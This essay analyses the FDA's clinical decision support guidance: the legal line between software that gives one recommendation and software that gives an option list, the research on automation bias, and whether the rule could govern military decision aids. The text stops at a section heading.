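# The FDA's distinction between single recommendations and option lists, and whether it could govern military decision aids

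## What does the FDA rule regulate, and what is automation bias?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that helps health professionals decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Some programs only remind a doctor that a patient is due for a mammogram, while others analyse a patient's record and recommend a treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some of this software as medical devices, a category that also includes hip implants and dialysis machines.

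Suppose a program helps a hospital doctor choose an antibiotic, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It could name a single drug, or it could list four suitable drugs and let the doctor pick. Both versions could use the same data and medical knowledge. In 2022 the FDA nevertheless interpreted the law to mean that the version naming one drug was a medical device, while the version listing four could avoid being one. The FDA relaxed that interpretation in January 2026 but kept the distinction.

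The FDA treats the two screens differently because doctors are likely to use them differently. A doctor who sees four names has to compare them, which means thinking about the patient. The FDA worried that a doctor who sees only one might click on it and move on without that thought, out of a habit psychologists call automation bias.

Software also advises military commanders and weapon operators, sometimes with one recommendation and sometimes with several. Whether the FDA's distinction could govern that software depends on what the medical rule does and whether the psychology behind it is sound. A decision aid, whether medical or military, is a program that gives a person information, options or a recommendation for a decision that the person makes. Its output is a single recommendation if it names one diagnosis, treatment or action, and an option list if it names several. A ranked list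 is an option list ordered from most to least recommended.

### What device status involves

The legal category of "device" includes even manual toothbrushes, so regulatory requirements vary with risk. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes Class I devices as low to moderate risk, Class II as moderate to high, and Class III as high. General controls, the baseline duties of manufacturers, apply to all classes unless a regulation exempts a product. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as performance standards and patient registries. Class III devices need FDA approval before sale.

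Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, the company may not sell the product until the agency sends a letter accepting that claim. Most Class I devices don't need a 510(k). If a new kind of product has no equivalent on the market, but general or special controls would still give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, its maker can ask for De Novo classification, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Premarket approval, the usual route for Class III devices, is the most stringent. The company must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

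Other duties continue after the first sale. Manufacturers must register their establishments and confirm the details every year, list their devices, and follow federal labeling rules. They also need a quality management system that covers design, manufacture, and servicing, and the FDA inspects their facilities. They must report to the FDA any incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, as well as certain malfunctions.

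If the antibiotic program is a device, its maker may need the FDA's clearance before a hospital can buy it, and has to keep records of how it designed the software and report serious harm. None of these requirements apply if the program is not a device.

The rule allows both versions. A company may sell software that names one drug if the software meets the device requirements, or if the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce them for that kind of software. An exempt program can reach doctors without the FDA having checked whether it lists the right drugs.

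### The four criteria

Congress wrote the exemption into the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. The act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the text now stands in the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title. For decision support the relevant part is section 520(o)(1)(E). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, divides it into four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them to escape device status:

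1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as the electrodes of a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
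4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, the intention being that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that passes all four tests is "non-device CDS" in the FDA's vocabulary.

Congress's criteria do not contain the words "list", "option" or "directive". The distinction between recommending one drug and listing four comes from the FDA's interpretation of what counts as supporting or providing a recommendation under Criterion 3. Software that produces a list can still be a device. For example, the FDA classes software that analyses an abnormality in an image and ranks possible diagnoses as a device, because its input fails Criterion 1. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is not exempt either, since Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals.

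The criteria are based on intended use. Criterion 4 requires that the software be intended to allow independent review, but it doesn't require evidence that doctors carry one out. A program that clearly explains its evidence could meet the criterion even if nobody on a ward opens the explanation after training.

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring an exempt software function back under device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, who will use it and where, and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption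 also leaves intact the FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for Class III. Severity of harm can therefore override the form of the output in determining whether software is regulated, which is relevant to military aids used in decisions about missiles.

Unlike the statute, the FDA's guidance does not bind companies or the agency itself. The FDA describes the guidance as its current thinking and tells companies that they may take another approach that satisfies the law. A company that thinks the FDA has misread Criterion 3 may therefore act on its own reading, but the FDA may then treat its product as a device sold unlawfully, and a court may agree.

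### Automation bias and its two errors

The FDA defines automation bias as the human propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes users watching the system and the task less closely and handing over more of the work to the system than its designers intended. In severe cases, users side with the system against contradictory evidence.

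Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following incorrect automated advice, as when a driver obeys a navigation app and turns into a street past a no-entry sign. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Kahn and colleagues quote a mild example from Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, who tried the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. Because nothing in the car called for attention, McNeill became absorbed in emails and calls and drove past exits.

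In the antibiotic program, a commission error would be prescribing the suggested drug to a patient whose chart records an allergy to it. An omission error would be missing the allergy because the program gave no warning. The FDA's distinction most directly addresses commission errors, since a doctor given a list of four drugs still has to choose among them. A list may not do much to prevent omission errors. If the best drug is missing from the list, a doctor who trusts the list may never think of it.

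Following bad advice is a sign of automation bias only if the user could have known that the advice was wrong. Experimenters therefore give their subjects access to evidence that contradicts it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people watched a set of gauges while performing a tracking task. Of 40 subjects, 39 made commission errors, meaning that they followed incorrect automated advice even though they could have checked other indications that contradicted it. Because this was a simplified laboratory task, the result doesn't show how often a doctor or an air-defence crew would do the same.

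Another experiment, in *Automation*, compared performance on identical events with and without an automated aid. The omission errors came from the aid itself, not from general carelessness. On events where no such error was at stake, people with the aid did modestly better than people without it. Forbidding decision aids would remove one source of mistakes but also lose some good decisions, which is a reason to regulate them instead.

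Researchers often discuss automation bias together with complacency, which means paying less attention to a system that seems to be working. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, which fits McNeill's emails fairly well.

People can over-rely on automation even without artificial intelligence or time pressure. Kahn and colleagues count the British Post Office scandal as a case of automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement. Officials had plenty of time to reconsider, but they still found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty. The FDA holds that urgency makes automation bias worse, and that may well be right,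 but having time to think evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers were classifying machines by how much they leave to the operator long before the FDA distinguished single recommendations from lists of options. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 runs roughly as follows.

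| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
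| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

At level 2, the antibiotic program would show every drug that could treat the infection. The doctor does all the selecting, and a long list may be little help. At level 3, the program removes most of the drugs first. The doctor still chooses from the rest, but the quality of the decision depends partly on what the program removed. At level 4, the program shows only one drug, and the doctor decides whether to accept it.

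The FDA's distinction falls between levels 3 and 4, so it looks like one step on a gradual scale. A ranked list makes that step even smaller. The list formally belongs at level 3, but a doctor who always takes the top entry is using it as though it were level 4.

A level 4 system proposes a single action and does nothing unless the person approves it. A level 6 system also proposes a single action but carries it out unless the person vetoes it, so hesitation or distraction has the same effect as consent. This difference matters more for weapons than for prescriptions. Cummings gives the example of the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. In the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The short veto window was one problem, but the displays were also confusing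 and often wrong, and the operators lacked training for such a complex system. A level 6 system is barely a decision aid in the sense used for medicine, because the person's role is mostly to stop a decision rather than make one.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed a limitation of the single ladder by separating four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. For example, software might classify a blurred shape as a missile launcher without human help, but leave an officer to decide entirely what to do about it.

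### Military decision aids

Military decision aids help commanders, their staffs or weapon operators make decisions. Medical device law does not cover software for choosing targets or planning operations, because that software has no medical purpose. It is governed chiefly by armed forces' own policies and the law of war. The concern about automation bias applies to military aids more easily than device law does. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues used a missile strike planning task to examine whether people rely more on automation when time is short.

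One common type of output would be a ranked target list. Software might combine drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals, pick out what appear to be enemy rocket launchers, and rank them by threat. An officer would review the list and decide which to attack. Another type is a set of courses of action, the military term for candidate plans presented to a commander. For a river crossing, the software might offer an assault at the northern bridge, a crossing at a ford further south, or a day's delay to bring up engineers, with estimated time and losses for each.

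Both outputs are lists, but they require different kinds of judgment. The three plans for the river are alternatives, and choosing one means rejecting the others, much as a doctor chooses among four antibiotics. The officer may strike all of the launchers, however, and each entry on that list is a separate claim that a particular object is a launcher and not, say, a lorry carrying pipes. A list of twenty targets can therefore contain twenty such claims without an alternative to any of them.

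## How does the FDA now tell a recommendation from a directive?

The FDA's current guidance on this distinction is dated January 29, 2026. It replaced a January 6 version with a minor correction, which removed leftover wording about time-critical decisions (those so urgent that the user is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning). In March, FDA officials Danielle Faruq and Aneesh Deoras explained the guidance to companies at a town hall, and the agency published the transcript as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

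The FDA judges each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. The four criteria cover what data the function uses (Criteria 1 and 2), what it produces (Criterion 3), and whether the professional can review the basis of its recommendation (Criterion 4).

The FDA does not intend to regulate a software function that is legally a device only because it gives one answer instead of several, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate". If the software is a device for any other reason, the FDA expects to regulate it unless a separate policy exempts it.

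### Data that make software a device whatever its output

Criterion 1 rules out software that analyses images, signals or patterns, and the FDA defines signals and patterns broadly. Signals include the chemical or optical response inside a laboratory analyser and the electrical activity recorded by a heart monitor. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling, and it gives examples instead of a cut-off.

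If a patient's record already contains a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from a portable heart monitor's report, software can read that diagnosis and offer a ranked list of treatments while still meeting the first three criteria. But the FDA classes software as a device if it takes five successive intervals between heartbeats from the monitor's data, detects a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. Recommending another test is a milder step than proposing treatments, but this software has interpreted the heartbeats itself.

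Software that analyzes medical images is still a device when it offers a list of options. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks possible diagnoses of an abnormality. The FDA tells readers to assume that a device example meets every criterion it is not said to fail, and the FDA does not say that this program fails Criterion 3, so the ranked list meets that criterion. The same is true of software that analyzes a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends approved treatment options.

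The distinction between lists and single recommendations can therefore change the outcome only for software that works from records, reports and isolated test results.

### What counts as a directive

Under Criterion 3, the FDA accepts software that provides a list of preventive, diagnostic or treatment options, a prioritized list of those options, or a list of possible next steps, such as an office visit or a chest scan. In each case, the maker must not intend the software to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software fails the criterion if it provides a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive".

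The word "output" means that phrase can cover advice as well as orders. In ordinary English, "give doxycycline" is a directive and "consider doxycycline" is a recommendation, but both name one drug, which the FDA treats as a specific output. For example, the FDA describes an antibiotic tool that fails Criterion 3 even though it names one drug only "for an HCP to consider" (an HCP is a health care professional).

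Even a number can be a specific output. When the moderator at the town hall asked about software that produces a single risk score, Deoras said it fails Criterion 3, as software that recommends a single drug does, but that the agency doesn't intend to enforce the requirements if a single score is clinically appropriate. A 12% risk of a heart attack isn't an instruction to a doctor, so "directive" is a rather misleading label for what the criterion excludes.

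A specific output doesn't count as a list of options just because a professional reviews it. Software that plans radiation therapy from a patient's scans is a device even though a professional reviews the plan. Its use of images would be enough to make it a device, but the FDA also says it fails Criterion 3 because the plan is a specific treatment directive.

The FDA sets no minimum length for a list of options, and two are evidently enough. In one example that passes the FDA's test, software looks at family history, earlier mammograms and a genetic test result, then recommends that the doctor consider more frequent mammography or an additional ultrasound. The FDA also does not require the options to be close in merit. A tool could rank one strong option above three weak ones and still produce a prioritized list, provided its maker did not intend it to direct the doctor's judgment.

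Some outputs pass even though they give only one piece of advice. The FDA accepts reminders that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test, alerts that advise cancelling a duplicate test order, and a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta-blocker. In 2026 it added a harder case, software that uses the diagnosis and a pathologist-confirmed biopsy result to tell a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for which the FDA approved a particular chemotherapy drug. Deoras confirmed that this software meets Criteria 1, 2 and 3, even though it shows only one drug.

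The likely explanation is that the chemotherapy tool reports a match between a patient and a drug's label without proposing treatment. That differs in meaning from a recommendation, but the difference may be small in practice, since an oncologist who reads "this patient qualifies for drug X" could be as tempted to stop looking for alternatives as one who reads "consider drug X". The number of options a product displays is a good first guide to how the FDA will treat it, but it isn't the whole test.

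### A device that the FDA leaves alone

Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that named one drug failed Criterion 3, with no exception. It still fails, but in January 2026 the FDA added a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce requirements that legally apply. The policy covers software that meets the other criteria "if only one option is clinically appropriate".

Such a tool is still a device, though in practice the company selling it may notice no difference from an exemption. The tool needs no clearance before sale, and the FDA doesn't expect the company to follow the other device rules. But Faruq explained at the town hall that the policy is for functions that fail Criterion 3. Some lawyers have described it differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes software with a single recommendation as potentially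 non-device CDS. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) correctly describes the policy as enforcement discretion, but then presents several of the FDA's single-output examples as software that could satisfy Criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) agrees with Faruq's account, and calls it unclear why the FDA hadn't simply widened its view of what meets the criterion.

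The legal status matters if the FDA changes its mind. Congress exempted non-device CDS by statute, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services must go through a formal process to bring a function back under device rules. A device has much weaker protection when the FDA is only choosing not to enforce its rules. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) points out that the agency can withdraw this discretion from one product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, also worry that the policy may not outlast the current administration, which makes it harder for a company to plan a product years ahead.

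The FDA is considering new rules for medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Whether the output is a list is not one of those two measures. A single-recommendation tool built on generative AI is legally a device even while the FDA leaves it alone, so such a framework could eventually apply to it.

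### Who decides what is clinically appropriate, and when?

The exception depends on a phrase that the FDA doesn't define. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists this as an open question because developers have no method for judging when a single recommendation qualifies.

The officials described the condition for the exception in two ways. Faruq said the policy covers cases where only one clinically appropriate recommendation exists, and the National Law Review summarises the condition the same way. Read strictly, this means the exception applies only if medicine allows exactly one option. But Deoras, answering the question about risk scores, said the condition was that providing a single score is clinically appropriate. That condition is much easier to meet, because it requires only that a single answer be a suitable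 form for the output.

The strict reading fits the text of the guidance better, but the looser one fits some of its examples. One example is a tool that recommends a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, taking account of the patient's age, other illnesses and preferences. It is hard to believe that only one such plan would ever be appropriate, especially when the patient's preferences can change it. Counting options hardly makes sense for a risk score, because the score is an estimate, not an action the doctor can choose.

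A company following the strict reading then has to settle who determines how many options are appropriate. The developer could do this before sale, by finding a condition for which the guidelines support one treatment and building a tool that always names it. This is simple to document, but a new drug could reach the market a year later and become a second appropriate option. The tool would then no longer qualify for the exception, even though its software had not changed.

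Alternatively, the software could decide for each patient whether to show one option or several. The FDA describes a tool that produces a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The tool may show only one diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". This is the closest the FDA comes to defining when a single option is acceptable, but it doesn't give a percentage for "highly improbable". The standard is also hard to apply to treatment. A patient's symptoms usually have one main cause, so evidence for one diagnosis counts against the others, but two antibiotics can both be good choices for the same infection.

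When the software decides, it also determines whether the doctor needs to see alternatives. If it wrongly dismisses a diagnosis, the doctor sees only the remaining one, with no sign that another is missing. The FDA expects the professional to review, revise and finalize the output, which is a safeguard, but this review happens after the software has narrowed the options.

In practice, the developer probably makes the first judgment at its own risk, and the FDA can disagree later. DLA Piper expects that developers may have to keep clinical data that justify offering a single recommendation. A company that wants an answer in advance can file a 513(g) request, which asks the FDA to formally determine whether its product is a device, or seek feedback through a Q-Submission. Neither process gives other companies a general definition.

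### The same output under different conditions

The FDA illustrates the exception with seven kinds of software, alongside ten altered versions that it would still regulate. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides from the town hall, marks which criterion each altered version fails. The pairs are useful because one condition changes while the output stays much the same.

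One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to strain on the heart. It gives one result, so it fails Criterion 3, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it because it fails Criterion 4: the doctor may have to act too soon to check how the software reached its result.

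The FDA draws a similar distinction for back pain. It will not act against software that recommends one course of care for a patient with chronic low back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. It does not extend this leniency to software that recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury, where a patient may need immediate intervention. Both tools could display the same words, "refer to a surgeon".

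The 24-hour figure is an example, not a general deadline. Gonzalez and Newberger complained in January that the FDA hadn't said what prediction period would qualify. At the town hall, Deoras said that software warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail Criterion 4, because the test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. Use in intensive care doesn't by itself determine whether software meets the criterion either. This approach is sensible, but it gives little guidance to a developer whose software predicts events over, say, three days.

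Of the ten altered versions, three fail because of urgency. The other seven fail because of the data they use, such as brain scans, or genetic information whose relevance nobody has established. One of those seven, software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or other signals, also directs the doctor's judgment, according to Deoras. None of the ten names one option when several would be appropriate.

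The guidance also has a separate list of 32 device functions. Many of them fail Criterion 3, but every one that does also fails at least one other criterion. The FDA has therefore given no example of software that it would actively regulate only because it offered one recommendation instead of a list. The rule is in the text, but the examples don't show how strictly the agency will apply it.

### One antibiotic tool, five versions

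The antibiotic program shows how these rules combine. Suppose it draws on the patient's record, the decision isn't urgent, and the doctor can review the basis of whatever the program recommends. Every version of the program then satisfies Criterion 4, and the versions differ only in their data and output.

| What the program does | Criterion 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists four suitable drugs, ranked or unranked | Passes | Non-device CDS |
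| Names one drug, the only appropriate one | Fails | Device, but the FDA intends not to enforce |
| Names one drug when several are appropriate | Fails | Regulated device |
| Names one drug after analysing spectroscopy data | Fails | Regulated device, because it also fails Criterion 1 |
| Lists four drugs after analysing spectroscopy data | Passes | Regulated device, because it fails Criterion 1 |

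The simplest case is a program that lists four drugs. The maker may rank them by preference, and the doctor may choose the top one every time without changing the program's legal status, as long as the maker did not intend the ranking to direct the doctor's judgment.

Suppose that allergies and kidney disease rule out three of the four drugs, and the program names only the remaining one. It would be absurd to list three drugs that could harm the patient, and the FDA no longer gives the company a reason to do so. A program that lists several drugs for most patients but names only one for patients like this resembles the FDA's differential-diagnosis tool, which Deoras said fails Criterion 3 and relies on enforcement discretion. So an occasional single answer seems to be enough to make the whole function a device in law, even if most doctors usually see a list.

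For another patient all four drugs would work, but the program still shows only the one it ranks highest. On the strict reading of "clinically appropriate", this is a regulated device. But its screen may be identical to the one in the previous case, so an inspector couldn't tell the two apart from the output and would have to know the medicine, the patient and perhaps which bacteria are resistant to which drugs in that hospital. The FDA's antibiotic example doesn't help, because the agency places it among tools with one appropriate recommendation without explaining what ruled out the other drugs.

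A program could use spectroscopy, which identifies substances by how they interact with light, to work out which bacteria a patient has. The FDA treats spectroscopy data as a signal, so the program fails Criterion 1. The exception for single recommendations therefore doesn't apply, and showing four drugs instead of one wouldn't change that. But if a laboratory identifies the bacteria with a legally marketed test and enters the result in the patient's record, the program may generally use that result as medical information. Its recommendation might be exactly the same, but a test that is itself subject to device regulation now does the interpreting instead of the program.

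A company's software could also make the important choice first and then offer a list. The FDA accepts software that works out which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to suit a patient best and then lists the available drugs in that class. By the same logic, an antibiotic program could choose one class, list four drugs in it, and pass Criterion 3. The doctor could compare the four drugs, but if the program had picked the wrong class, all four might be wrong.

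## Why did the FDA draw the line in 2022 and relax it in 2026?

The FDA now classifies a tool that names one drug as a device, but mostly chooses not to regulate it. This policy grew out of a dispute that began soon after Congress created the exemption in December 2016. The agency published two drafts before settling on a strict reading of the exemption in 2022, and defended that reading until the last days of the Biden administration. A year later, under new leadership, it kept the reading but stopped enforcing part of it.

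### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

The FDA released its first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, on December 8, 2017, according to comments from the Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020). Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* notes that in the draft, the FDA promised leniency for some tools used by patients but did not say whether it would do the same for any professional tools that fell outside the exemption.

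The FDA released a second draft on September 27, 2019, and allowed 90 days for comments. The draft used risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, of which the FDA is a member. The categories depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information matters to the decision. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software* (2019) explains that the FDA used them to interpret Criterion 3, the requirement that software support or provide recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Clarifying Clinical Decision Support*, software could meet the criterion if it only informed a doctor's decision, but not if it drove the decision or itself treated or diagnosed.

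In 2019 the FDA already thought that Criterion 3 limited how much influence software could have, which it measured by the role the software's information played in the decision. If the software only informed a professional, the remaining test was whether the professional could independently review the basis for its advice. An antibiotic program that named one drug and explained why might have qualified if the FDA thought it only informed the choice.

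The final guidance of September 28, 2022 dropped the risk categories. In its Federal Register notice, the FDA attributed this to the comments it had received and said the final version focused solely on the statutory criteria. The notice does not mention automation bias. According to the petitioners who later challenged the guidance, the 2019 draft did not mention it either. If they are right, companies had commented on the risk framework but never had the chance to comment on the automation bias argument that replaced it.

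MedTech Dive reported that some developers found the FDA's clear answer helpful, including Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions.

### The argument of 2022

The FDA said that two features of software affect whether it supports a professional's judgment or replaces it: the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. Its argument about single recommendations had four steps:

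1. People tend to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems.
2. This may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list of options or complete information. The user is then more likely to accept the output without considering other evidence.
3. Software that gives such an output directs the professional to a specific action and substitutes for the professional's judgment.
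4. Congress exempted software that supports or provides recommendations, so software that directs fails Criterion 3.

The second step is a claim about human behaviour that experiments can test. The FDA qualified it with "may" in one sentence and left the word out in the next.

The third step is harder to defend, even if the second is true. Criterion 3 is about what the software is intended to do, but automation bias is a tendency in the people who use it. A senior consultant who tells a junior doctor "I'd use doxycycline here" is making a recommendation, even if the junior doctor always follows such advice. A company can certainly foresee that tired doctors will accept whatever its program suggests, but foreseeing this doesn't turn the suggestion into an order, and the FDA's argument needed a reason why it would.

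The argument also doesn't quite match the rule. In the second step, the FDA contrasted a single output with a list of options "or complete information". By that reasoning, a program that named one drug but laid out all the evidence for and against it should have worried the FDA less. Under the rule, though, a specific output failed Criterion 3 however much information came with it.

The FDA reasoned similarly about urgent decisions, which leave a user too little time to consider other information. It therefore held that software for time-critical decisions failed Criterion 3 as well as Criterion 4, the independent review requirement.

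A short note at the end of the discussion had the widest effect. In it, the FDA said that a risk score or risk probability for a specific disease counted as a specific output, as did a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. The worry about automation bias still applies to a risk score, since a doctor might well accept it uncritically, but a score doesn't direct the doctor to a specific action.

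### Does "recommendations" exclude a single recommendation?

The main challenge came from the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, which petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance and propose it again. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* describes a set of questions and answers from December 20, 2024, in which the agency repeated that exempt software provides information or options, not a single recommendation. The FDA denied the petition on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration.

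According to Ropes & Gray, the FDA argued in its denial that its interpretation followed the statute's plain language and gave meaning to each word Congress chose. Because Congress exempted software intended for "supporting or providing recommendations", in the plural, the FDA reasoned that software providing only one recommendation falls outside the exemption.

This is a weak reading of ordinary English. A shop that sells bicycles may sell only one to each customer, and an antibiotic program that names one drug for each patient provides thousands of recommendations in a year. The statute describes the purpose of the software, not what appears on one screen. Under the Dictionary Act, a federal law on how to read statutes, plural words also include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise.

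The FDA's best answer would be that the context does indicate otherwise. In Criterion 4, Congress wrote that the professional should not rely primarily on "any of such recommendations" when deciding about "an individual patient". The phrase could suggest several recommendations for the same patient. But it could equally mean any one of the recommendations the software gives over time, so it gives the FDA little support.

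The FDA's own examples are also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the plural. In 2022, as now, it accepted reminders and duplicate-order alerts that give only one piece of advice about one patient. If the plural excludes a program that names one drug, it should exclude these too.

A better textual argument for the FDA rests on the word "recommendation" itself. A recommendation leaves the decision to the person who receives it, so software that issues orders doesn't provide recommendations, however many orders it issues. But that argument wouldn't exclude a program that offers one drug for a doctor to consider, which is the case the FDA and its critics disagree about. If the dispute reached a court, the judges would have to decide which reading is best, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

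### Other objections from industry

The coalition's broadest complaint was that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. In *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Industry Group Petitions FDA to Withdraw CDS*, Epstein Becker Green, the law firm that filed the petition, reports the charge that the agency was attempting an "end run around" the Cures Act. The coalition read the exemption as covering software that advises doctors and lets them see how it reached its conclusion. MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted the FDA to confirm that exempt software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency would not automatically make software a device.

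The FDA's reply, that it was giving meaning to each word, justifies the limit on urgent uses better than the minimum of two options. Congress did not mention urgency, but the limit can rest on Criterion 4, which requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, because review takes time. A textual basis for the two-option minimum is much harder to find.

The coalition also objected that the final guidance contained concepts absent from the draft. According to Enzyme's *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023), a central question in the petition is whether the FDA broke the law by adding them. An agency must be able to change a draft after reading comments, or there would be little point in asking for them. But the complaint is stronger when the new concept determines which products need clearance, as this one did.

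A more practical criticism, which the law firm Frier Levitt describes as common, was that developers had to build "artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best path. Covington similarly says that companies struggled to satisfy the FDA while following established practice. A company could instead name one drug and seek clearance, but clearance takes time and money, and adding a second drug to the screen takes almost none of either. The rule therefore gave companies a reason to add a second drug even when doing so made their advice worse.

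Ropes & Gray's account of the denial includes no reply to this objection. The FDA in effect answered it a year later, when it stopped enforcing device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The coalition also warned that the guidance would harm patients by discouraging new products, according to Al-Faruque (2023) in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*. The FDA replied that "innovation is meaningless" without assurance that innovative devices are safe and effective. That is a fair defence of device regulation in general, but it assumes the point in dispute. Congress had decided that some decision support software did not need the FDA's assurance, and the coalition and the FDA disagreed about which software that was.

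### Senator Cassidy asks for the evidence

On April 17, 2024, Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician and the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, sent FDA Commissioner Robert Califf a letter with eight questions and a deadline of May 1 (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He asked what evidence on automation bias the FDA had reviewed, and whether it had any adverse event reports showing an effect on patient safety. He also asked how many decision support tools the FDA had found to be devices before it finished the guidance.

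These were good questions to ask about a rule that depended on a psychological claim, but they set a demanding standard. If a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a program, the hospital may record the mistake as the doctor's, and perhaps nobody will report the program. A lack of adverse event reports would therefore be only weak evidence that automation bias was harmless.

In the letter, Cassidy accused the FDA of expanding its authority without showing that these tools were "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The statute requires that finding only when the FDA regulates a function that meets the four criteria for exemption. Cassidy was therefore assuming that single-recommendation tools met those criteria, which the FDA denied.

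In the letter, Cassidy also conceded, perhaps unintentionally, that software which directs a provider's care falls outside the exemption, which he described as covering software that "supplements and does not direct" that care. The FDA agreed, but the two sides differed over whether naming one option amounts to directing. Cassidy's first example of helpful software was a program that calculates a patient's risk of complications from a procedure, and a risk score of that kind failed Criterion 3 under the 2022 guidance.

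Cassidy was also concerned about the effect on medical practice. According to the letter, many of the newly regulated developers were small practices that had built their own tools. Such practices may not think of themselves as device manufacturers. Ropes & Gray reports no specific answer from the FDA to this concern either. In the guidance, the FDA presented its rule as a way to keep software from substituting for doctors' judgment, but critics thought the agency was intruding on that judgment by controlling which advice doctors could easily get.

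### The First Amendment petition

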